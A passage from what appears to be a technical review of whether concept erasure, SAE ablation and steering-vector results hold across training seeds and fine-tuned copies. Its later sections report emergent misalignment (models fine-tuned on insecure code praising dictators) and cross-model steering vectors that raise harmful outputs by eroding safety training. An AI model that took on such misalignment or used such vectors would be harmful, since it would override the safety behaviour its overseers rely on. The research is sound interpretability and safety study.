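In Gemma-2-2B the two types nearly agreed, with significant effects in 26 of 26 and 24 of 25 layers, so the choice of SAE does not always change the conclusion. Cho and colleagues report a larger contrast with a third collection, LlamaScope, where the word kept roughly its original rank after 96% to 98% of ablations. But those SAEs come from Llama-based models, so the difference could be due to the model as much as to the SAE. Different types of SAE also differ in more ways than two seeds of one type, so the Gemma-3-1B gap may overstate the effect of changing the seed. The gap is still good evidence that an ablation result can depend on which SAE supplied the feature, even when the language model is unchanged.

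Training an SAE for longer may not solve the problem. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that longer training made decoder directions more alike across seeds, but agreement in the features' activity and effects lagged behind. If this holds generally, then for part of training, two SAEs will look well matched by direction but fail the output test.

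Steering experiments, like most ablation experiments, do not test whether matched features have the same effect. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* compares how well different SAEs steer a language model by sampling 300 features from each and having another model judge the outputs. Because the features were sampled independently, the comparison gives only an average for each SAE.

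*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) shows that measurements that take little compute can help predict an edit's effects in language models, as the layer error did in vision encoders. Duan measured 300 features in each of four models and used statistics such as how crowded a feature's direction is to predict how consistently it would steer and how much it would disturb other features. The predictions were useful in all four models, though weaker in Gemma-2-2B, and the best predictor differed from model to model. Duan trained no SAEs and compared no seeds, but these differences are a reason to recalibrate a screening rule such as Li's bound on each new model.

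All of Li's SAEs were also trained on the same encoder's activations. If the underlying model is retrained as well, matching features become an even weaker guide to the effect of an edit. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* reports results for a two-layer transformer trained from several seeds. At least 98% of SAE features at the later layers had a match with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.89. But when predictions about the causal effects of individual components were carried from one training run to another, their correlation with the actual effects was only about 0.5 to 0.7.

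## Linear concept erasure in separately trained models

Linear concept erasure doesn't require matching features between training runs, because it doesn't start from a learned list of features. An experimenter labels texts for a concept such as sentiment, records the model's activations on them and calculates which part of the activations to remove. To repeat this on another run, the experimenter only has to record new activations and redo the calculation. Some erasure methods also come with a proof of what they remove, which holds for any run they are refitted on.

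### What linear erasure guarantees

Let X be a review's activation and Z its label, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. To block linear classifiers, *LEACE* makes the average activations of the two classes equal. An equivalent condition is Cov(X, Z) = 0, which means that no coordinate of the activation rises or falls with the label on average. If a share p of the reviews is positive and δ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, then

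Cov(X, Z) = p(1 − p) δ

The covariance is therefore zero exactly when the two averages coincide.

One half of the proof shows that if both classes have the same average activation, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess. A linear classifier gives each activation a score, wᵀX + b. The usual loss functions are convex, so the average loss over a class is at least as high as the loss at the class's average score. Since the two classes have the same average activation, they also have the same average score, and giving every review that score does at least as well as the classifier.

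Here, "beating a constant guess" means achieving a lower average loss, which is different from accuracy or ranking. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still rank the classes better than chance when their averages are equal. Suppose four positive reviews score 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four negative ones score −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both classes average zero, but labeling scores above zero as positive and the rest as negative is right 75% of the time.

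### From repeated projections to one formula

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from *Null It Out* (2020), erases a concept in rounds. The experimenter trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects the activations onto its nullspace (the directions that don't affect its score), then trains a new classifier on the projected activations. The final eraser is the product of all the projections. For a concept with two values, each round removes one dimension.

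One round of projection is rarely enough, because the classifier's direction usually differs from that of the gap between the class averages. Suppose the gap is δ = (1, 1) and the noise has variance 1 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second. The best linear classifier gives more weight to the less noisy coordinate, so its direction is (4, 1). Projecting out that direction leaves 51% of the gap's length.

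Two later papers found that removing a single well-chosen direction can work as well. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) chooses the direction from the class averages and reports protection comparable to 35 rounds of INLP, while disturbing the similarities between other words less. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), removing one direction from a set of word vectors cut a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to almost 50%.

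LEACE finds the best edit of this kind without any training. Among all the maps that combine a linear map with a constant shift and bring the covariance to zero, it gives the one with the smallest average squared change to the activations:

r(x) = x − W⁺(WΣ_XZ)(WΣ_XZ)⁺W(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation and Σ_XZ is Cov(X, Z). W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, which also exists for matrices without an ordinary inverse. All of these quantities come from one model's activations. For a concept with two values and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula simplifies to

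r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The fraction measures how strongly x expresses the concept along Σ⁻¹δ, the direction of the least-squares classifier. The formula then subtracts that amount along the gap δ. In the example, LEACE measures along (4, 1) but subtracts along (1, 1), so it removes the whole gap in one step. If the experimenter knows the label z of every new review, they can make an even smaller edit, x − δ(z − p), which shifts each class to the common average.

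*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that the ablation formula a − (a·u)u is a special case of LEACE when the activations have zero mean and equal variance in every direction. Without those conditions, ablating the difference of means still removes that difference, but it generally changes the activations more than necessary. The paper also shows that subtracting twice as much reverses the covariance between the activations and the concept, which swaps the concept for its opposite.

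### What a rotation does to an eraser

The simplest effect a new pretraining seed could have is to rotate the activations. Let x_B = Qx_A for every text, where Q is a rotation matrix, so that QᵀQ = I. Assume for simplicity that the activations have an average of zero, and let P be the matrix that LEACE computes for run A. In run B, the gap is Qδ and the covariance matrix is QΣQᵀ. Putting these into the formula gives run B's eraser:

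P_B = QPQᵀ

Applied to run B, the refitted eraser QPQᵀ gives QPQᵀQx_A = Q(Px_A). This is a rotated copy of run A's erased activations, so the same guarantee holds. If the experimenter transfers P unchanged, the remaining gap is PQδ, which is zero only if Qδ lies on the same line as δ.

Two dimensions are enough to show the difference. In run A, let positive reviews average (1, 0) and negative ones (−1, 0), with equal noise in both directions. LEACE then sets the first coordinate to zero. If run B is run A rotated by 60 degrees, these are the results:

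| Eraser applied to run B | Positive average | Negative average | Share of the gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, −0.87) | 100% |
| Run A's, transferred | (0, 0.87) | (0, −0.87) | 87% |
| Refitted to run B | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0% |

If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the classes are equally common, the best linear classifier is right 84% of the time before the edit, 81% after the transferred edit, and 50% after the refitted edit.

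The share of the gap that a transferred eraser leaves is the sine of the angle between the two gaps. In high dimensions, a random rotation makes almost any direction nearly perpendicular to its old position. With 768 dimensions, the eraser would typically leave about 99.9% of the gap and remove an unrelated direction instead. Transfer is therefore likely to fail even between two runs with identical geometry.

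An experimenter without labels for run B could record both runs' activations on the same texts, estimate the rotation Q from them and erase the concept in run B with QPQᵀ. The result depends on how accurately Q is estimated, so refitting is safer when labels are available.

### Why real runs differ by more than a rotation

If two runs differed only by rotations of their layers, with the weights adjusted to match, they would give identical outputs on every text, but the Pythia runs that Fehlauer and colleagues compared do not. The BERT runs that Sellam and colleagues trained also seem to differ by more than a rotation. For each of several pretraining seeds, they fine-tuned five models on the pronoun task described earlier and averaged the five gender correlations. These averages had a spread of 0.11 around 0.45, while the averages for random groups of five models had a spread of 0.05. After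 further fine-tuning runs, the averages for two of the pretraining seeds still differed by 0.20, whereas fine-tuning two rotated copies of one model should give about the same average for both.

The same algebra works for LEACE when the two runs differ by any invertible matrix M, not just a rotation. If x_B = Mx_A, then P_B = MPM⁻¹, and run B's erased activations are again M times run A's. An ordinary perpendicular projection does not have this property, because stretching a space changes which directions are perpendicular.

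No single matrix is likely to relate two real runs exactly. The guarantee still holds after refitting on each run, since the proof depends only on that run's averages and covariances. But the information that survives erasure may then differ between runs.

### What the guarantee leaves open

LEACE's guarantee covers linear classifiers applied to the edited activations, on texts like those used for fitting. It can fail within a subgroup of those texts. Suppose that in run A, praise raises some coordinate by 1 in reviews of comedies and lowers it by 1 in equally many reviews of dramas. Praise then has no average effect on the coordinate, so LEACE may leave it intact, and a linear classifier trained only on comedies can still use it to predict sentiment. If praise raises the coordinate in both genres in run B, LEACE will remove that average difference. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes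 erasure over the whole dataset from erasure within each category of a task.

Nonlinear classifiers can recover much of an erased concept. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, two of them still predicted gender from the edited word vectors with more than 90% accuracy. A network's later layers are nonlinear too, so the model may still use a concept that no linear classifier can find. Two runs can have the same averages and covariances but different amounts of this nonlinear information, and LEACE would apply the same edit to both.

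The damage to other abilities may also vary between runs. LEACE makes the smallest change in squared distance, but a small change can still do a lot of damage if the model relies on the erased direction for something else. The gap for sentiment might overlap with a feature for star ratings in one run and be nearly perpendicular to it in another. A variant called SPLINCE reduces this risk for one chosen task by preserving the covariance between the activations and the task's labels.

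Refitting LEACE on ten seeds and finding linear classifiers at chance each time therefore mostly shows that the code works. The informative measurements are those the proof doesn't cover, such as how much of the concept a nonlinear classifier recovers and how the model's behaviour changes.

### Trained nonlinear erasers

Methods that target nonlinear information usually have to train an eraser, which brings in another seed. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* trains an autoencoder whose encoder turns an activation x into a code z of 512 numbers. The decoder rebuilds x from the code and the concept label c. Since the decoder gets the label separately, the code doesn't need to carry it. The loss is

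loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · HSIC(z, c)

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation and HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures linear and nonlinear dependence. With a suitable choice of kernel, it is zero only if the code and the label are independent. If the reconstruction is perfect, the code is independent of the label and the concept is unrelated to everything else in the activation, then the code provably keeps all the other information. Nothing guarantees that training gets that far.

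The main experiment removed gender from representations of short biographies while trying to preserve the person's profession. New nonlinear classifiers trained on the codes reached roughly these accuracies:

| Source of the activations | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.7% of the time, so these classifiers could extract little gender information. A more sensitive statistical test on two other datasets, with race as the concept, detected no dependence in samples of 1,000 codes. With samples of 5,000, it detected dependence in 13 of 20 tries on one dataset and 10 of 20 on the other.

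The four models differ in architecture, size and training data, so the range from 56% to 63% doesn't estimate variation between pretraining seeds. The paper trained each eraser with five seeds but reports only the seed with the best trade-off between erasure and usefulness. If results are normally distributed across seeds, the best of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations better than the mean. The ranking of methods may still be fair, since all were selected this way, but someone who trains a single eraser will probably get a somewhat worse result. *MUtE* (2026), which tests another nonlinear eraser on word vectors and text representations, reports averages over five evaluations, which are a better guide to a typical outcome.

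### Erasing from weights and embeddings

Removing a model's knowledge of a subject such as Harry Potter is a different task from closing the gap between two class averages, and no comparable formula identifies the weights involved. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, use SAE features to find them. Their method, PISCES, has four steps:

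1. Find SAE features that promote or suppress words connected with the concept, and discard unsuitable ones by hand.
2. Use the SAE to express each output vector of the feed-forward layers as a combination of features.
3. Select the vectors in which a concept feature is strong, and push that feature's strength to the opposite sign.
4. Rebuild these vectors and put them back into the model.

Across eleven concepts, the edited Gemma 2 2B kept 14.3% of its original accuracy on questions about the erased concept, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 7.7%. Fine-tuning on related text that did not contain the answers raised these figures to 51.5% and 65.4%.

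The result depended heavily on which features the SAE contained. For golf, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found nine features in Gemma that clearly represented the subject, and the edited model kept 3.8% of its accuracy. For uranium, they used seven features that did not represent uranium specifically, some of which represented nuclear topics in general, and the model kept 36.8%. Many SAE features don't recur when the SAE is retrained with a new seed, so a concept that is easy to erase with one SAE might be hard to erase with another. The published confidence intervals don't account for this because they reflect variation between questions, not between SAEs.

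*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) introduces EMBER, a method that edits token embeddings, the vectors with which a model first represents each token. EMBER also learns a feature dictionary, but by approximating the table of embeddings as a product of two smaller tables. One lists the features, and the other records how strongly each feature contributes to each token's embedding. In the second table, EMBER keeps only the largest 1% of entries for each feature and sets the rest to zero. It then subtracts the features connected with the concept from the embeddings of relevant tokens, such as "Hogwarts".

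The factorisation starts from random numbers, so Suslik and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with five seeds on five concepts. Each seed also drew a new sample of unrelated text. EMBER alone left Llama 3.1 8B with 40.8% accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the erased concept, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. They also tested EMBER with RMU, a fine-tuning method that pushes the activations for the concept towards random vectors. After relearning, accuracy was 67.9% with RMU alone and 44.8% with EMBER added, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 3.4 points, so a lucky algorithm seed is unlikely to explain the difference. Before relearning, the difference was only 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from variation between seeds.

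The choice of dictionary had a large effect even with the model fixed. When Suslik and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma's embeddings and used those SAEs' features instead, a combined score for erasure and preserved abilities fell from 0.72 to 0.41.

They also retested PISCES on eight concepts and found that how successful an erasure looks depends on the question format. When the edited Gemma had to write its own answers, it was right 6.5% of the time. On multiple-choice questions it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 74.2% before the edit and 25% for guessing. Comparing seeds on only one of these formats could therefore miss a real difference.

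### Which seeds the experiments varied

| Method | Learned feature dictionary | What the experiments varied |
|---|---|---|
| INLP and a single-direction eraser | No | Five random initialisations of the erasers |
| LEACE | No | Several sizes of Pythia and LLaMA |
| MidSteer | No | Language models and image generators |
| Nonlinear autoencoder | No | Four language models; five eraser seeds, with the best one reported |
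| PISCES | SAE | Two language models and eleven concepts |
| EMBER | Sparse factorisation of the embeddings | Two language models and 18 concepts; five algorithm seeds on five of the concepts |

Success on several models is evidence that a method is widely useful, but it doesn't show how much the method's results vary between pretraining seeds.

No published work appears to test INLP or LEACE across the BERT runs of Sellam and colleagues or the Pythia runs of van der Wal and colleagues, although van der Wal and colleagues suggest using their models to test interventions. Sellam and colleagues did test a different kind of bias reduction on 25 BERT runs. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tracks bias scores through the training of ten 410M Pythia seeds, and these scores would be a useful baseline for an erasure experiment.

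The closest result on Pythia seeds comes from editing the prompt. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies a stage of training when models choose the wrong one of two names more often than chance. Replacing the second occurrence of a repeated name with a different name moved the model's preference towards the correct answer in all nine 160M runs tested. The improvement ranged from 0.58 to 1.51 in the model's raw scores, so its direction was much more consistent than its size. An eraser might behave differently because it acts inside the model.

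The missing experiment would need little compute. LEACE requires only the means and covariances of labelled activations, which an experimenter could collect from ten small Pythia runs without training anything. After erasing the concept in each run, the experimenter would measure how well a nonlinear probe can still recover it, the next-token prediction error, and some behaviour that depends on the concept. Repeating these measurements after removing a random direction instead would show how much of the effect is specific to the concept.

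## Steering vectors across seeds and fine-tuned copies

Steering adds a vector to the activations where erasure removes a component, but the usual recipe starts from the same gap between two averages. Braun used a version called contrastive activation addition. Each training example is a multiple-choice question, such as whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. The experimenter runs the model on it twice, once with the answer that shows the target behaviour (here, impatience) and once with the other answer, and records the activation at the answer token each time. The steering vector is the average difference over n questions:

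s = (1/n) Σ [a(question, target answer) − a(question, other answer)]

To steer, the experimenter adds λs to the activations at the same layer while the model generates text, where λ sets the strength.

Repeating this recipe raises three separate questions: whether the same model gives the same vector again, whether only one vector can produce a given change in behaviour, and whether a vector from one training run works in a model from another.

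### The same model with different examples

When the model is fixed, a steering vector can vary only with the examples used to compute it. Braun took 500 questions for each of 36 behaviours, drew random subsets, and compared each subset's vector with the vector from all 500. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 questions and above 0.95 with 150.

These figures are somewhat inflated, because each subset is part of the 500 questions it is compared with. If the questions are independent draws, a cosine of 0.95 at 150 questions implies that two vectors from separate sets of 150 would have a cosine of about 0.86, and two from separate sets of 250, the number Braun normally used, would have a cosine of about 0.91.

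The wording of the prompts matters much more. Braun's seven prompt types differed in whether the answer was already filled in, whether an instruction encouraged the behaviour, and whether five worked examples came first. The cosine similarity between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, depending on which two prompt types produced them. One likely reason is that a model does a different computation when it is about to choose an answer than when it has just read one.

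A difference of means can also mix several concepts, in proportions that may vary with the prompts. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) found that a vector built from unsafe and safe replies contained components related to refusing requests. Removing those components changed how the steered model behaved.

Vectors from all of Braun's prompt types pushed the model towards the target answer on average, but about a third of the test questions moved the other way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Behaviours that responded well to one prompt type usually responded well to the others, with correlations often above 0.8. On individual questions, the correlations were much lower, and some were negative. Two vectors can have the same average effect and still help on different questions, so a comparison between training runs should look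 at individual questions too.

Some of this unreliability can be predicted before steering. When the differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions, the vector averaged from them had a larger effect and moved fewer questions the wrong way. An average of scattered differences represents each of them poorly. If a vector works in one run and fails in another, an experimenter could check whether the differences were more scattered in the run where it failed.

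### Whether behaviour singles out one vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that many vectors have the same effect on a model's behaviour, so a steering vector is not identifiable from the model's outputs. By this argument, the fact that a vector makes a model more formal does not show that it is the model's representation of formality.

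Their argument starts from a model's logits, the raw scores it gives every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. For a small steering strength α, the logits o on a prompt x change approximately in proportion to the vector v:

o(x, v, α) ≈ o(x) + αJ(x)v

The Jacobian J(x) gives how much each logit changes when each activation coordinate changes slightly. Its null space contains every vector v₀ with J(x)v₀ = 0. Adding v₀ to v does not change the approximate output, since J(x)(v + v₀) = J(x)v.

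Suppose activations have three coordinates, and only the first affects the logits for "good" and "bad". Adding (2, 0, 0) or (2, 3, 0) then changes those logits by the same amount, although the two vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.55. But projecting (2, 0, 0) out of the activation (1, 0, 0) removes all of the first coordinate, while projecting out (2, 3, 0) leaves 69% of it. Two directions with the same steering effect can therefore have different effects when ablated.

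The algebra is correct, but it applies only if v₀ lies in the Jacobian's null space for every prompt. The Jacobian has one row per vocabulary token and one column per activation coordinate. With tens of thousands of rows and a few thousand columns, it need not have a nontrivial null space.

Venkatesh and Kurapath collected activations on 200 prompts and counted the directions in which these varied appreciably, rather than measuring the Jacobian's null space. They found about 60 such directions out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 116 and 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. But pushing activations along a direction in which they vary little may still have a large effect, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the low-variation directions coincide with the null space. The sample size also limits the count, since 200 prompts could show variation in at most 199 directions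 if each contributed one activation.

### Testing the equivalence

In their main experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath compared steering with v to steering with v plus a random vector perpendicular to it, for five traits in both models. Other models scored the outputs for each trait. They measured the difference in Cohen's d, which is the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. The difference averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen over ten random vectors per trait.

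Two samples of 100 outputs from the same distribution would differ by about 0.11 on average, so these additions probably had little effect on the scores. But showing equivalence would require a confidence interval that lies entirely within the range that counts as negligible.

The additions may also have been too small to test the claim. Each had length 1, and the paper does not give the length of v. If v had length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 would turn it by less than 6 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the original). Almost any steering method would still work after a change that small.

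An appendix repeats the comparison with additions as long as v, and these results count against the claim. The additions shifted the logits 54% to 105% as much as steering with v had, whereas directions in the null space would have shifted them by almost nothing.

Venkatesh and Kurapath compare this shift with the one caused by replacing v with a random vector of the same length. Adding v⊥ produced a shift only 47% to 73% as large, which they take as support for equivalence. However, the random vector is about √2 times as far from v as v + v⊥ is, so if every direction affected the logits equally, the ratio would be 1/√2, or 71%. The Qwen figures, 67% to 73%, are about what one would expect from a model with no null space.

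Some of the trait scores also differed by more than the 0.2 threshold. In a test with 50 random directions per trait, the average difference was 0.29 for sentiment in Qwen and 0.27 in Llama. In another test, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute the 0.7 differences to noisier scores on these traits. But Cohen's d divides the gap between averages by the spread of the scores, so noisier scores would make d smaller for the same gap.

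They also compared the difference-of-means vector with the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet Cohen's d stayed below 0.27. The lowest cosine was for sentiment in Llama, where d was 0.19. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the same method could equally have returned a cosine of +0.54. By the paper's own formula, reversing the vector would reverse its effect, and trying this would have been an easy check.

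Two vectors can also look equivalent because neither has much effect, as when one raises a formality score from 0.50 to 0.52 and the other raises it from 0.50 to 0.51. Ruling this out requires comparing the steered scores with the score without steering. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot trait scores at strengths from 0 to 3 for v and its perturbed version, but their table for the principal-component comparison gives only cosines and values of d. The table therefore doesn't establish that two different directions both steer the model.

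Braun's experiments are better evidence that different vectors can steer the same behaviour, because they measure every effect against the unsteered model. Vectors with cosines as low as 0.07 all increased the target behaviour on average. Since one model can yield vectors this different, two training runs that yield different vectors may still represent the concept in the same way.

### An unchanged vector in another pretraining run

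A change of coordinates between training runs affects steering vectors in the same way it affects erasers. Venkatesh and Kurapath consider a second network whose activations are A times the first's, for some invertible matrix A, and whose next layer compensates for the change. They show that if v steers the first network, the vector that has the same effect on the second is Av, not v.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* tests what happens when somebody adds the original v anyway. The first experiment uses a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters, trained to track nested brackets. Three vectors built in one seed gave three different results in four others:

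| Vector | Result in the other seeds |
|---|---|
| Shifts the model's estimate of nesting depth | Nearly the same effect as in the original seed |
| Stops the model marking a sequence as invalid | Same effect only at about four times the strength |
| Amplifies the signal for closing brackets | Accuracy fell by 18 points at a strength that had no effect in the original seed |

The first result depends on how the seeds were trained. Unlike ordinary pretraining runs, all five used the same input and output weights, which the experimenter copied from the first seed and froze. This tied the depth direction to the same output coordinates in every run.

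The second experiment used one public seed of Pythia-70m to build steering vectors for sentiment, a preference between names and the size of numbers, then applied them unchanged to other public seeds. Measured by KL divergence, all three vectors changed the other seeds' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the original seed.

The paper calls this "inverted" transfer, but KL divergence doesn't show which way the probabilities moved. Suppose a model gives "good" and "bad" a probability of 0.5 each. A vector that changes these to 0.8 and 0.2 produces the same KL divergence from the original as one that changes them to 0.2 and 0.8. A vector that makes the model produce nonsense can also produce the same KL divergence. The experiment therefore shows that the transferred vectors were disruptive, but not how they affected sentiment. Scoring the sentiment of the outputs would have settled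 that, and comparing the transferred vector with a random one of the same length would have shown whether it still had any specific effect.

The paper's analysis of rotations suggests that it may have had none. For each pair of seeds, R is the rotation that brings their activations closest together. If R were the identity matrix I, the coordinates would already agree. In Pythia-70m, the distance ‖R − I‖ averaged 31.99, almost exactly the 32 expected for a random rotation in 512 dimensions, and a comparison of the rotations' eigenvalues also found no departure from randomness. As with the transferred erasers, such a rotation would leave a vector nearly perpendicular to its old position, with a typical absolute cosine of about 0.04, so a sentiment vector from one seed would be close to a random direction in another.

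An SAE from one Pythia seed, applied unchanged to another seed's activations, often reconstructed them worse than a constant guess would. After correcting for the rotation, it explained 85% to 99% of the variance in those activations. Individual features still behaved quite differently. The correlation between a feature's activity on the two seeds' activations averaged only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer.

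One of the paper's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Without any correction, the average best cosine between SAE directions from different seeds was 0.91 to 0.93 at the middle layers. After a random rotation, the best match among a few thousand directions would be below 0.2. The cosines may be high because the SAEs started from the same directions and kept much of that similarity during training.

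According to the abstract, fitting a rotation transfers steering vectors between models, but the paper reports no experiment that steers with a rotated vector. It also does not recompute the vectors in each of the other seeds. The Pythia results are therefore evidence that steering vectors do not transfer unchanged, but they do not show whether rotated vectors work or how reliably the difference-of-means method works when refitted for each seed.

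### Vectors moved through a fitted map

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, did steer with converted vectors, between models from different families. They ran both models on the same texts and stacked the activations in two tables, H₁ for the source model and H₂ for the target. Then they found the matrix T that best predicts one from the other by least squares:

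T = the matrix that minimises ‖H₂ − H₁T‖

The converted vector is v₁T. The map need not be a rotation, and it works between models with different numbers of coordinates.

The converted vectors worked about as well as the target model's own. On seven multiple-choice concepts, Huang and colleagues also tried leaving out the map or replacing it with random numbers. Steering Llama 2 towards accepting correction with a converted vector from Llama 3.1 raised the probability of the intended answers from 64% to 91%. Without the map, the probability fell to 56%. With random maps, the probabilities mostly stayed close to 50%, the level expected from guessing between two answers.

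The main version of this test is flawed because Huang and colleagues fitted the map on the same contrasting texts that define the steering vector. A difference of means is a weighted sum of the rows of H₁, so if the map predicts every row of H₂ exactly, it turns the source model's vector into the target model's own vector. With fewer texts than activation coordinates, least squares can usually achieve an exact fit, and so recover the target's own vector, even if the two models have nothing in common. This would explain why, for the multiple-choice concepts, the mapped vector often gives probabilities within a few tenths of a point of those for the target's own vector.

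Huang and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which they fitted the map on texts about a different concept. The table gives the percentage of harmful outputs when they steered each model towards harmfulness:

| Steered model | No steering | Own vector | Source of converted vector | Map fitted on harmfulness texts | Map fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 96 | Qwen2 7B | 96 | 94 |
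| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 96 | Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 36 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0 | 88 | Llama 2 7B | 90 | 42 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0 | 88 | Llama 3.1 8B | 88 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 100 | Llama 2 7B | 96 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 100 | Qwen2 7B | 98 | 64 |

The stricter test cut the effect considerably in five of the six cases, but every converted vector still produced far more harmful output than no steering. This is good evidence that models from different families share some structure that a linear map can transfer, and that this structure isn't limited to the texts used to fit the map. There was no random-map control for harmfulness, so part of the increase could come from a less specific disruption of the models' safety training.

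The same problem affects another result, in which a vector from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 produced harmful outputs more than 85% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter version. In the small model, the rate never exceeded 54%. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a weak model controlling a strong one. However, they fitted the map on harmfulness texts, so most of the converted vector's effect may come from the larger model's own activations.

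Models trained with the same recipe but different seeds share their data and architecture, so we would expect a map between them to work at least as well as a map between model families. A direct test would fit the map on unrelated text, use it to convert a steering vector from one model to another, and compare the converted vector's effect on the intended trait with the effects of a vector refitted on the second model and a random vector.

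### Emergent misalignment in fine-tuned copies

Most claims that separately trained models share a steering direction are about copies of one model that were fine-tuned differently. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts the original finding by Betley and colleagues. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code.

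Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) proposed that different kinds of harmful training lead to the same internal change. For each fine-tuned copy, they computed a misalignment direction as a difference of means. Most cosine similarities between directions from different copies were above 0.8, and ablating one copy's direction reduced misalignment in others. This looks like the evidence of transfer that was missing for the Pythia vectors, since an edit from one trained model worked unchanged in another.

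Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the agreement depends on using similar training data. The datasets behind the high cosines all consisted of requests for advice followed by harmful answers. Li and colleagues added datasets in other formats and averaged the cosines between misalignment directions over layers:

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
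|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

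The fifth row is the most informative because its two datasets have the same content. Rewriting the medical advice as code was enough to reduce the cosine to 0.46.

Before ablation, the Olmo copy trained on medical advice gave coherent but misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Ablating its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code copy raised it to 15.3%. Someone who assumed that ablating the insecure-code direction would reduce misalignment in any copy would therefore have made this one worse.

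The cause of the increase is unclear. The two directions have a cosine near zero, so ablating the insecure-code direction barely changes the medical copy's own direction, and the rate probably rose because of something else the ablation removed. Li and colleagues report only these three conditions, which don't include ablating a random direction at the same layer. Without that control, we can't tell whether the increase was specific to the insecure-code direction or whether any ablation there would have raised the rate.

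This evidence limits how far the shared direction extends across datasets, but we can infer little from it about seeds. To isolate the effect of the fine-tuning seed, an experimenter would have to train several copies on the same dataset, changing only the seed, and compare their directions.

### Why the copies agree

All the copies in such a comparison start from the same weights, so they start with the same activation coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* reports how far those coordinates rotate during training and between seeds. For a rotation R in d dimensions, the average cosine between a direction and its rotated position is 1 − ‖R − I‖²/2d. Between step 3,000 and step 143,000 of one Pythia-70m run, ‖R − I‖ at the middle layer was 16.81, which gives an average cosine of 0.72. Between different seeds, the same formula gives almost exactly zero. If directions keep that much of their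 position through nearly all of pretraining, a short fine-tuning run probably moves them very little. Cosines of 0.8 between copies are therefore much less surprising than they would be between pretraining seeds.

The copies may also inherit the misalignment direction. Nadaf looked for it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning, by running identical responses through the model under two system prompts. One prompt described the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the responses were the same, the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this in four subject areas and found a four-dimensional subspace for each. On a scale where 1 means identical, these subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random ones.

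Interventions suggest that fine-tuning uses this existing structure. When Nadaf projected the subspace out of the activations throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while projecting out a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Removing the original subspace also prevented the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have blocked more than general misalignment. Adding the subspace's direction to the original model, without any harmful training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. All the results come from one model.

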